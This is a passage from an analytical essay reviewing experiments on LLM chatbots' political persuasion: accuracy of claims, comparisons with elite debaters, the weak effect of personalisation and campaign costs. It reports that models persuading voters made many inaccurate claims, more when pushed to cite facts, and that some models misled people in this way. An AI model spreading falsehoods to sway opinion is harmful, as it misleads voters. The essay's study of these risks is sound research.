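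Many of the additional claims were wrong. The researchers checked 466,769 claims using an LLM with web search, whose ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate overall. But when the instructions emphasised facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version.

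Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would have an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent (nearly seven) would be inaccurate. The average condition produced 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16 per cent (about one) were inaccurate.

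The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But after accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers also found no sign that inaccurate ones helped. David Rand, a senior author, made the same point to Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to supply two dozen facts for one side of an argument may run out of good ones. Rand also told AIhub that arguments built on accurate facts "can still mislead by omission".

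Training models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 percentage points more accurate and no less persuasive. A developer who cared about accuracy could therefore probably keep much of the persuasive effect.

Because chatbots make inaccurate claims, a campaign would again have to check its messages, as in the 960-advertisement example. Staff can check 960 advertisements before sending them, but they can't check a chatbot's replies in advance, since it writes them during the conversation. A million conversations at 22.5 claims each would contain 22.5 million claims. Software could check most of them as the chatbot wrote them, but it would make mistakes, and the campaign would be responsible for any false claims it missed.

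### Conversations about candidates

People may hold only weak opinions on many of the 707 issues. Persuading them about presidential candidates is a harder test, and closer to what Cambridge Analytica claimed to have done. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election.

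*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the candidate the model favoured by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was larger among people who had opposed that candidate, and when the model discussed policies rather than personality. In Massachusetts, opinion on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved by more than 10 points. Lin and colleagues also ran the experiment around the 2025 elections in Canada, with about 1,500 people, and Poland, with about 2,100. Scientific American reported stronger effects there than in the United States.

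The most likely reason the effect was smaller in America is that people had less to learn. Hackenburg and colleagues, writing in Science, cite earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade when they received information about candidates they knew little about. Most Americans in 2024 already had plenty of information about Trump, but many voters would hardly have thought about a ballot measure on psychedelics. If this explanation is right, LLMs are least persuasive in the kind of election that made Cambridge Analytica famous, and would help campaigns more in obscure local contests and referendums.

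Vargiu and Nai say that even the smaller effect is larger than that of an average political advertisement. But it is a change in an average rating, which doesn't necessarily mean that any votes changed. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That may have made some of them wary, but they had also agreed to listen.

Lin and colleagues looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations and also found that supplying factual information was one of the best predictors of success. Appeals to emotion and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less effective. Most of the models' claims were accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country, even though they were instructed to stay factual.

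### Debating champions and professional canvassers

Campaigns can already hire people to argue for them, so the value of an LLM depends partly on how it compares with a skilled human. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared six recent models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000.

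Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The researchers again measured opinion on a 0 to 100 scale and compared the results with those of a control group that chatted about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
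| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their results improved by only about a point, which could have been chance.

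The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error from −1.7 to 1.6.

This is the best evidence available on why LLMs persuade so well in conversation. Limiting the AI to a human debater's message length and speed cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the limited version much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, while its ratings for enjoyment and understanding fell only about half as far. If the AI had special insight into people's psychology, it should have kept at least part of its lead in short messages, but under these limits it was about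 as good as a well-prepared champion debater.

Because the researchers limited length and speed together, the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The human persuaders also could not paste text or type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser who could paste prepared paragraphs would be faster and might close some of the gap.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very poor at telling when their partner gave them bad information. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

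In a final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Participants who talked with a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

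A difference of more than three to one against professionals is striking, and it can't be explained by people moving a slider on a survey just to please the researchers. But the participants were only deciding what to do with a pound they had just been given, and the canvassers were typing to strangers online, where a good manner and a friendly face don't help. The researchers caution that the results might be different for large donations or votes.

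### Newer models and older studies

Chatbots also compare well with real campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. In the first, conversations with LLMs raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video on the same subject raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the effect was 13.6 points for the models and an estimated 5.9 for a video. The researchers adapted that estimate from an earlier study because the video had failed to play.

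These figures count people who switched to support, so we can't compare them with the average ratings in the other experiments. The comparison with video is also uneven, because the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds while a typical conversation contained over 600 words from the chatbot. A campaign can still use it to judge what each format achieves as people would normally encounter it, assuming they pay attention to both.

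Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments and Grok was generally the least. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people holding the position it argued for by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The order was the same for both issues. A campaign's results would therefore depend on which company's model it used and on whether that company allowed political persuasion.

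Chen and colleagues tested the instruction that had worked best in the Science experiments, which was to emphasise evidence, and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude a little, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also had an LLM rate 4,790 of the conversations. Opinions did not change more in conversations that used sources and numbers prominently, but they changed much more in those that included a suggestion to do something concrete, such as sign a petition.

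The cause may run the other way in that last result, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already being persuaded. Rating how prominent the evidence is also differs from counting claims, and newer models may offer plenty of facts without special instructions. Chen and colleagues also question the Nature study, in which Lin and colleagues tested the importance of facts by forbidding a model to use them. That restriction may have made the model worse at arguing in general. The evidence that conversations persuade better than advertisements is stronger than the evidence about why they do.

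*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found no advantage for AI. The difference between LLMs and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, which was well within the range of chance. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be half a point.

This result conflicts with the newer experiments less than it appears to. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the studies they included tested models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of their 12 estimates came from single messages, where other researchers had also found LLMs and people about equally persuasive. The estimates varied widely, and about three quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies. They found that the model, the format and the subject together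 explained most of that variation, but with only 12 estimates, three factors could fit the results well by chance.

### Variety or sustained argument

LLMs have removed the writing part of the creative bottleneck. A campaign can now have 960 messages, or a different one for every voter, without hiring writers, but it still has to find out which messages work. Even the single-message experiment of 2024, which had 25,982 participants, had fewer than 36 people for each of its 720 messages, which was enough to compare models but far too few to measure each message's effect precisely.

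Variety does have some value, which we can estimate from that experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, after allowing for the model and the issue. If effects follow a normal distribution, the best of ten drafts will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a campaign that could identify it would gain 1.54 × 3.4, or about 5 points. If it had to choose by testing each draft on 36 people, random error would lead it to pick the wrong draft fairly often, and the expected gain would fall to about 3 points.

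These figures are probably too high for today's models. Some of the spread came from very weak models whose messages barely made sense. When the Science experiments used predictions to choose among a commercial model's replies, the gain was only 0.6 points. But the calculation shows a way to use variety that takes less data than the one Cambridge Analytica advertised. A campaign can test ten drafts on 36 readers each, 360 in total, and send the highest-scoring draft to everyone. This needs no personality profiles and far fewer than the 600,000 readers required to test 960 advertisements properly.

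Most of what LLMs add to persuasion comes from sustained argument. The same model had an effect of 6.9 points with a written message and about 50% more when it could talk with people, and LLMs beat expert humans only when they could write faster and at greater length. Cambridge Analytica had no comparable product, so its record is poor evidence about how persuasive such conversations can be. It is better evidence about sending a different advertisement to each type of person. LLMs make this cheaper, but they don't make the advertisements much more persuasive.

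Sustained argument also requires much more of the voter. An advertisement can take less than a minute, and people may see it without choosing to. The conversations in the two largest sets of experiments typically lasted nine to fourteen minutes, and the researchers paid the participants.

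## Matching messages to people

Cambridge Analytica's pitch depended on the idea that a message suited to someone's personality persuades them much better than one written for everybody. LLMs have made such messages cheap to write. But tailoring helps a campaign only if the tailored message works better than the one the campaign would otherwise have sent, and many experiments have compared tailored messages with something else.

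### Personality and Facebook advertising

The best-known evidence for the idea comes from advertisements for consumer products. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, but it did let them select people by the pages they liked. The researchers therefore used a database of users who had taken a 100-question personality test to find the pages whose fans scored highest and lowest on a trait. For example, fans of "Stargate" tended to be introverted and fans of "Making People Laugh" extraverted.

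In the first campaign, a British beauty retailer advertised to women for seven days. Some of the advertisements were meant for extraverts and others for introverts, and the researchers aimed both kinds at both audiences. The campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw the kind that matched their audience were 54 per cent more likely to buy something than women who saw the other kind, with 151 purchases per million people compared with 98.

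Matching made no difference to clicks. The University of South Australia (UniSA, 2018) pointed out that some mismatched advertisements drew more clicks than matched ones, and that overall click rates were slightly below the industry average.

The second campaign promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness, meaning a preference for novelty over convention. It reached 84,176 people, and those who saw a matching advertisement were 31 per cent more likely to install the app.

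The third promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were mostly introverted. The company's usual advertisement began "Ready? FIRE!", while the researchers' version used the line "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The new version led to 15 per cent more installations. The researchers did not show the two versions to an extraverted audience, so the new one may just have been a better advertisement. They did offer further evidence that this was not the whole explanation.

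### Who saw the advertisements

*Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, a letter by Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), argued that these experiments could not show that matching caused the extra sales. Matz and colleagues chose the advertisements and the audiences, but Facebook decided which members of each audience saw which advertisement, partly by predicting who would respond. If Facebook showed the extraverts' advertisement to keen shoppers in the extraverted audience and to casual browsers in the introverted one, matching would appear to work even if personality had no effect.

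In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that delivery software could distort field studies in general, but thought it unlikely to explain their results. The first campaign partly supports them. If Facebook had found better customers for one of the advertisements, that advertisement should have sold more to both audiences. Instead, each sold more to the audience it was written for. The software could still have produced this pattern, but only by finding better customers for a different advertisement in each audience. The third campaign compared two advertisements in a single audience, so it can't rule out the simpler explanation that Facebook found better customers for one of them.

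Researchers still face this problem. Platforms offer free tools for comparing advertisements, often called A-B tests, but these tools also let the platform choose different users for different advertisements, which Braun and Schwartz (2024) call "divergent delivery". As the post *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains, an experimenter then can't separate the effect of an advertisement from the effect of the platform's choice of audience. Most experiments on political tailoring avoid the problem because they are survey experiments, in which researchers assign the messages themselves.

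### The best single message

The first two campaigns compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones. Even with perfect random assignment, this comparison would have been of limited use to a campaign manager, because no campaign would deliberately send everyone the wrong message. Without personal data, a campaign would test its messages and send the most effective one to everybody, so tailored messages need to work better than that one.

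Suppose half the voters are young and half are old, and a campaign has one message about jobs and another about hospitals. The numbers below are percentage points of added support.

| Message sent | Young voters | Old voters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Hospitals | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Each group's own message | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Each group's wrong message | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Tailoring adds 3.5 points here, 40 per cent more than the 2.5 points from the jobs message alone. Comparing it with the wrong messages instead would make the gain look like 250 per cent.

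Now suppose that old voters like the jobs message just as much as the one about hospitals.

| Message sent | Young voters | Old voters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Hospitals | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Each group's own message | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Each group's wrong message | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |

An experiment that compared matched messages with mismatched ones would still show a 75 per cent advantage for tailoring. But the campaign could get the same result by sending everyone the message about jobs.

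With two messages, tailoring beats the best single message only if some people respond better to the other message. If they make up a share *s* of the audience and the other message works *d* points better on them, the gain is *s* × *d*. In the first table that is 0.5 × 2, or 1 point. These calculations assume that the campaign knows which group everyone belongs to. If it relied on a classifier that was right only 60 per cent of the time, the gain in the first table would disappear.

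The figures that Matz and colleagues published allow the same comparison for the beauty campaign. The table gives purchases per million people.

| Advertisement | Introverted audience | Extraverted audience | Both audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| For introverts | 159 | 114 | 136 |
| For extraverts | 81 | 144 | 114 |
| Matched to the audience | 159 | 144 | 151 |

Matching advertisements to personality produced 11 per cent more purchases than showing everyone the introverts' advertisement, rather than 54 per cent more. All of that gain came from extraverts, who made 117 purchases after seeing their own advertisement and 90 after seeing the other one. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The retailer would have needed a test to find out which advertisement was better overall, but could have run it without knowing anyone's personality.

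In the crossword campaign, matching gained nothing, because the advertisement written for people low in openness did better with both audiences. Among people high in openness, 0.54 per cent of those who saw that advertisement installed the app, compared with 0.48 per cent of those who saw the one written for them. The difference could be chance, but it gives no reason to prefer the tailored version.

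People may differ even less in how they respond to political messages. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, notes that political scientists have consistently found that advertisements have small and uniform effects. If each message moves every group by about the same amount, the best message for one group will usually be the best for the others too.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) nevertheless found a case where tailoring beat the best single message. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about either an immigration bill or a universal basic income, and used the results to train a model to predict which video would work best on each person. They then assigned over 5,000 more people either to a control group or to watch a random video, the video that had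 done best overall, or the one the model picked for them.

Choosing videos by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, was up to 70 per cent more persuasive than showing everyone the single best video. If the best video moved opinion by 2 points, the chosen videos would move it by up to 3.4. Using two, three or four characteristics brought no further benefit. The advantage varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

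This is the best evidence for political tailoring, but it gives little support to Cambridge Analytica's version. To tailor messages this way, a campaign would need one fact about each voter, which it could often find in an ordinary voter file, and a large experiment to learn which video persuaded which voters. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that learning what works is harder in politics than in commerce. A company can see whether someone bought its product, but a campaign has little reliable information about whether anyone changed their mind.

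### Messages that LLMs write for one person

Tappin's team chose among existing videos. An LLM can write a new message for each person, which should fit better. Hackenburg and Margetts tested this in 2023 with 8,587 Americans, who first reported ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote some of them a 200-word message using one to nine of these facts. Others received a generic message, a message tailored to the wrong facts, or no message.

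On average, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points, the generic ones by 6.2, and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. The gaps between the tailored messages and each of the other two types could have been due to chance, but the generic messages were clearly more persuasive than the wrongly tailored ones. On one of the four issues, sanctions against China, the generic message moved opinion by 11.9 points and the tailored one by 7.3. Each additional fact given to GPT-4 was associated with a further 0.13 points of persuasion, which could also have been due to chance.

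Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that the best arguments on these issues may be the ones that appeal to most people. They also thought that GPT-4 might misjudge what particular groups believe or reduce them to stereotypes. The tailoring also seems to have been faint, since participants were only about 4 percentage points more likely to say that a message would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to them when it was tailored than when it was generic. GPT-4 was instructed not to mention the personal facts, which may have made it harder to use them well.

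The researchers called the generic message the "best message", but they had not tested it against other generic messages. GPT-4 wrote it without seeing personal data. If a campaign tested several generic drafts and kept the most persuasive one, tailored messages would be less likely to beat it.

Argyle and colleagues found similar results in other experiments with written messages. AI-written messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and there was no evidence that microtargeted messages did better than a single generic one.

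Simchon and colleagues found a small advantage for political advertisements that matched people's openness to experience. Two of their four studies tested the advertisements on people, and the other two showed that an LLM could produce matched advertisements automatically. In a simulation based on participants' ratings of how persuasive the advertisements were, the researchers estimated that matching would persuade up to 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. But someone can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their opinion.

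A later paper, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, again compared advertisements that matched people's openness with ones that did not. The matched advertisements kept their advantage even when people were warned. This weakens the case for using labels to protect voters, but it doesn't show how matched advertisements would compare with the single advertisement that works best when shown to everybody.

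### Advertisements and appeals for money

Newer research outside politics has also found that LLMs write well for people in general, with mixed results for personalisation. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, by Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), 400 people compared advertisements that LLMs and human experts had written for particular personality traits, and preferred the LLM's version 51.1 per cent of the time, effectively a tie. In a second study, 800 people compared LLM and human advertisements based on general principles such as authority and scarcity, and preferred the LLM's version 59.1 per cent of the time. The second study's advertisements also used images, so personalisation may not explain the difference. Neither study compared a tailored advertisement directly with a generic one.

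Experiments with donation appeals allow a more direct comparison, and they measure what people do with money. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) divided Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw six short posts for cancer charities, three written by humans and three by GPT-4.5. Each set of three included a generic post, one written for the participant's own group and one written for a very different group. Participants could give the charities any part of a ten-cent bonus.

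In the first experiment, with 658 participants, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, personalised posts received an average of 13.7 per cent of the bonus and generic posts received 11.1 per cent. That is almost a quarter more, but the difference is only about a quarter of a cent. Donations to all six posts also came from the same ten cents, so a personalised post could have taken money from the others without anyone giving more overall.

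It is unclear why the results changed. The researchers used the same GPT-4.5 posts both times but recruited new human writers, who wrote personalised posts for people like themselves and could win a prize. These writers may have understood their readers better. But the researchers found no clear sign that personalisation helped human posts more than GPT-4.5's, so the change could also be due to chance.

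Targeting errors had a clearer effect. In the second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's generic and personalised posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 on a seven-point scale, but gave posts meant for a different group only 4.55. Hackenburg and Margetts's results were similar. Because accurate personalisation added little and mismatches made messages less persuasive, a campaign with poor data could do better by ignoring it. Real errors would usually be milder than those in these experiments, though. Caffier and colleagues' mismatched posts were meant for people who differed from the reader in every respect.

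### Tailoring in conversation

A conversation gives an LLM more opportunity to use what it knows about a person. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either GPT-4 or another human, and gave some of these opponents demographic information about the person they were debating. People who debated GPT-4 when it had this information had 81 per cent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human.

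The 81 per cent figure is an increase in odds, not probability, so it is easy to misread. If someone has a 50 per cent chance of moving towards a human opponent's view, the odds are 1 to 1. An 81 per cent increase makes them 1.81 to 1, a probability of 64 per cent. Meguellati and colleagues describe the same result as GPT-4 being more persuasive than the human in about two thirds of debates.

The comparison also changed two things at once, because GPT-4 replaced a human and had personal information. Without the information, GPT-4 still did better than humans, but by a smaller margin that could have been due to chance. The information may well have helped, but the 81 per cent figure does not measure how much. The experiment was also too small to measure a modest benefit precisely, because its 900 participants were divided among many versions of the debate.

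A similar problem affects an experiment that Caffier and colleagues cite, in which people gave more to charity after a personalised conversation with a chatbot. The other participants had talked about an unrelated subject, so the extra donations could have come from talking about charity rather than from the personalisation.

Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of personal information in the large experiments published in Science. They compared chatbots that had it with chatbots that did not, and tried three ways of using it:

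- In the simplest version, the chatbot's instructions included the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for holding it.
- In another, the researchers trained models on past conversations together with such reasons and nine facts about each person, such as age and party.
- In the last, a separate model used all of this information to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

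Personalisation had a small but real effect, adding an average of 0.43 points on a 0 to 100 scale, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Telling a chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points, about five times the average for personalisation, and required no personal data.

This result is harder to dismiss than the one for GPT-4's written messages. The chatbots had people's own reasons for their opinions, which should be more useful than their age or religion, and the last method could learn from tens of thousands of earlier conversations. But even the chatbots without personal data could respond to what participants told them. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of having information before the conversation starts, not the value of adapting to someone during it.

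### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. The table shows how large the advantage of tailoring looks against different alternatives.

| Experiment | Alternative to tailoring | Advantage of tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty advertisements | The wrong advertisement | 54% more purchases |
| Beauty advertisements | The better advertisement for everyone | 11% more purchases, possibly chance |
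| GPT-4's written messages | A message for someone else | 55% larger effect, possibly chance |
| GPT-4's written messages | A generic message | 22% smaller effect, possibly chance |
| Policy videos | The best video for everyone | Up to 70% larger effect |
| Debates with GPT-4 | A human opponent | 81% higher odds of moving closer |
| Conversations in the Science experiments | A chatbot without personal data | 0.43 points |

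The same data on beauty products or GPT-4's messages can make tailoring look powerful or nearly worthless, depending on the comparison. If Hackenburg and Margetts had left out the generic message, they would have found a 55 per cent advantage for tailoring, almost identical to the one Matz and colleagues reported.

The comparison can't explain the policy videos, where tailoring beat a strong alternative. The most likely reason is that Tappin and colleagues had measured how different people responded to each video, whereas GPT-4 had to guess what would appeal to someone from a few facts about them. Guessing from stereotypes could easily work worse than not tailoring at all. But measuring responses isn't enough, since the chatbots in the Science experiments gained less than a point from tailoring even when trained on earlier results. The videos may also have differed more in whom they appealed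 to than a single LLM's replies would.

Ratings of persuasiveness are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. In Caffier and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between a post's rating and the money it received was only 0.34 to 0.38. Studies that rely on ratings, such as Simchon and colleagues', could therefore find an advantage for matched messages that would be smaller or absent if they measured people's opinions or actions. Purchases are better evidence, but buying make-up is very different from changing a political opinion.

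It is less clear how much the kind of personal information matters. Matz's and Simchon's teams used personality, while most of the LLM experiments used demographic facts or existing opinions. Personality might be more useful, as Cambridge Analytica claimed, but no one has shown this by giving the same LLM each kind of information and comparing the results with a well-tested generic message.

Whether people read a message or had a conversation explains less about the effect of tailoring than it first appears to. Tailoring looked powerful in the debates but added very little in the Science experiments, though both used conversations. The two results may not conflict when each is expressed as a comparison between chatbots with and without personal data, because the debate results are too imprecise to show whether the benefit was large or small.

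### Fears modelled on Cambridge Analytica

LLMs can change opinions, but in experiments they do nearly as well, and sometimes better, without knowing anything about the person. This gives little support to the many warnings that assume better technology will make Cambridge Analytica's pitch true, with an LLM studying someone's data, finding a psychological weakness and writing the message that exploits it. Rand summarized the research on videos by saying that targeting is often worthwhile but "clearly not mind control".

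Privacy may justify laws that keep personal data away from campaigns, but those laws would probably remove only a small part of an LLM's power to persuade.

Researchers have barely tested some other forms of tailoring, such as adapting to someone's reactions during a conversation. In the small experiment by Wei and colleagues, a chatbot's rated persuasiveness rose by 1.42 points on a seven-point scale when it secretly received people's heart rate and pupil size. The advantage fell to 0.33 points after the researchers told participants about the sensors, but they always did so halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity may have contributed to the drop.

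Experiments that measure whether a tailored argument changes someone's opinion would also miss the effect of attempts to stop people voting. In *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) studied online advertisements from the 2016 election that used "Martin Luther King Jr." as a keyword to find non-white users and discourage them from voting. They concluded that such efforts probably reduced turnout. This mainly involved choosing who saw the advertisements, so a campaign could do it without any psychological profile.

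LLMs may be best suited to the least tested form of tailoring, which draws on long contact with one person. A chatbot that someone uses every day for a year could learn which arguments they accept, whom they trust and when they are likely to listen, and could raise a subject repeatedly without holding a political debate. The experiments on tailoring gave LLMs a few facts or a short written explanation, and usually one opportunity to persuade. They are good evidence about persuasion by a stranger who has some information about a person, which is roughly what Cambridge Analytica offered, but poor evidence about persuasion by an assistant that the person uses regularly.

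## Reaching people

In most experiments on LLM persuasion, researchers paid participants, so nearly everyone assigned to a message or conversation received it. Campaigns have to find their own audience. Cambridge Analytica bought advertising, as its competitors did, and its personal data could at best help it decide whom to pay to reach. An LLM can write an advertisement or hold a conversation, but voters still have to see the advertisement or agree to talk.

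### Receiving and accepting

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, and can then accept or reject it. Survey experiments guarantee the first step and measure the second, so a campaign can't learn from them how many voters would have received the message in ordinary life.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged in their Science paper that AI persuasion in the real world "faces a critical bottleneck", because it is unclear how many people will keep up a demanding political discussion with a chatbot outside a survey.

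Multiplying the average effect in an experiment by the share of voters a campaign reaches can overstate the campaign's effect, because the people who are easiest to reach are often the hardest to persuade. Suppose half of voters follow politics closely. One in five of them receives a campaign's message, which moves them by 1 point. Only one in fifty of the other voters receives it, but it moves them by 5 points. Overall, 11 per cent of voters receive the message, and an experiment on a cross-section of voters would find an average effect of 3 points. Multiplying these gives 0.33 points, but the actual effect on the electorate is 0.15 points, less than half as much.

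The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach usually matters more than the quality of a message because reach varies much more. Popular online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the best messages are rarely even ten times as persuasive as average ones. The same reasoning applies to conversations with LLMs. In the *Science* experiments, a conversation was about one and a half times as persuasive as a written message from the same model, so a written message that reached twice as many people would have a larger total effect.

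### The cost of starting a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, before some of them compared newer models with campaign videos. They began with two survey experiments that compared how persuasive chatbots and videos were among people who received them.

In the first study, 5,198 people talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for cheaper tuition at state colleges. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or pretended to be human.

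The second experiment, with 5,267 participants, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign video advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered immigration, the minimum wage and transgender people's use of restrooms. The chatbot again did no better than the videos, and it did slightly worse on one of the two ways of scoring opinion.

Chen and colleagues then tried to get people to talk with a chatbot outside an experiment. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms, and 55 people wrote at least one message. In a second trial, they offered $1 to anyone who took part. They spent $96.35 on advertisements and $168 on gift cards, and got 102 conversations. They also calculated that a campaign could recruit people through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, at $2.39 per conversation.

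They calculated the cost per persuaded voter by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the effect on that person. If a conversation raises support by 5 percentage points, 20 conversations produce one additional supporter on average. At $2.39 per conversation, each additional supporter costs about $48 (2.39 ÷ 0.05).

The comparison was with unskippable YouTube advertisements, which campaign practitioners said cost about $50 per thousand showings in the 2024 election.

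| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

Running the LLM accounted for only about 5 cents of the $3.68, so a free model would have cut the cost per persuaded voter by little more than 1 per cent. Cheaper computing therefore saves almost nothing for a campaign that has to recruit people one at a time.

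### The assumption that makes chatbots cheaper

In the table, a chatbot conversation has a hundred times the effect of an advertisement, although the two were about equally persuasive in the experiments. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would keep 100 per cent of its experimental effect in a real campaign but that an advertisement would keep only 1 per cent, because they had told participants to pay careful attention to the video and YouTube can't make its viewers do that.

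The 1 per cent figure came from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. Their estimates ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent. The researchers chose the lowest estimate because real campaigns often have very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

Advertising cost 5 cents per showing and had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points in the experiment, so its cost per persuaded voter is $1 divided by the share of that effect that survives. The next table applies different shares to both advertisements and chatbots.

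| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Advertisements | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 to $7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 to $526 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $80 to $123 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

The published comparison takes its advertising figure from the top row and its chatbot figures from the bottom row. If advertisements keep 14 per cent of their effect, as the median expert estimates, advertising costs about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than even the most optimistic estimate for chatbots. The published comparison ranks chatbots as cheaper, but that ranking reverses once advertisements keep more than about 2.1 per cent of their effect.

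Chatbots probably keep a larger share of their persuasive effect than advertisements do, since someone who has clicked on an invitation and typed a message is paying attention. But a conversation through Prolific costs 48 times as much as showing an advertisement, so it has to be 48 times as persuasive to be equally good value. If advertisements keep 14 per cent of their effect, a chatbot that keeps all of its effect is only about seven times as persuasive.

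Chatbots may lose some of their effect on people recruited through Meta. Chen and colleagues noticed from the transcripts that these people were less willing to engage than the Prolific participants. Their cost estimate of $53 for the $1 trial includes people who wrote only one message. Counting only the 73 people who wrote at least two raises it to about $73.

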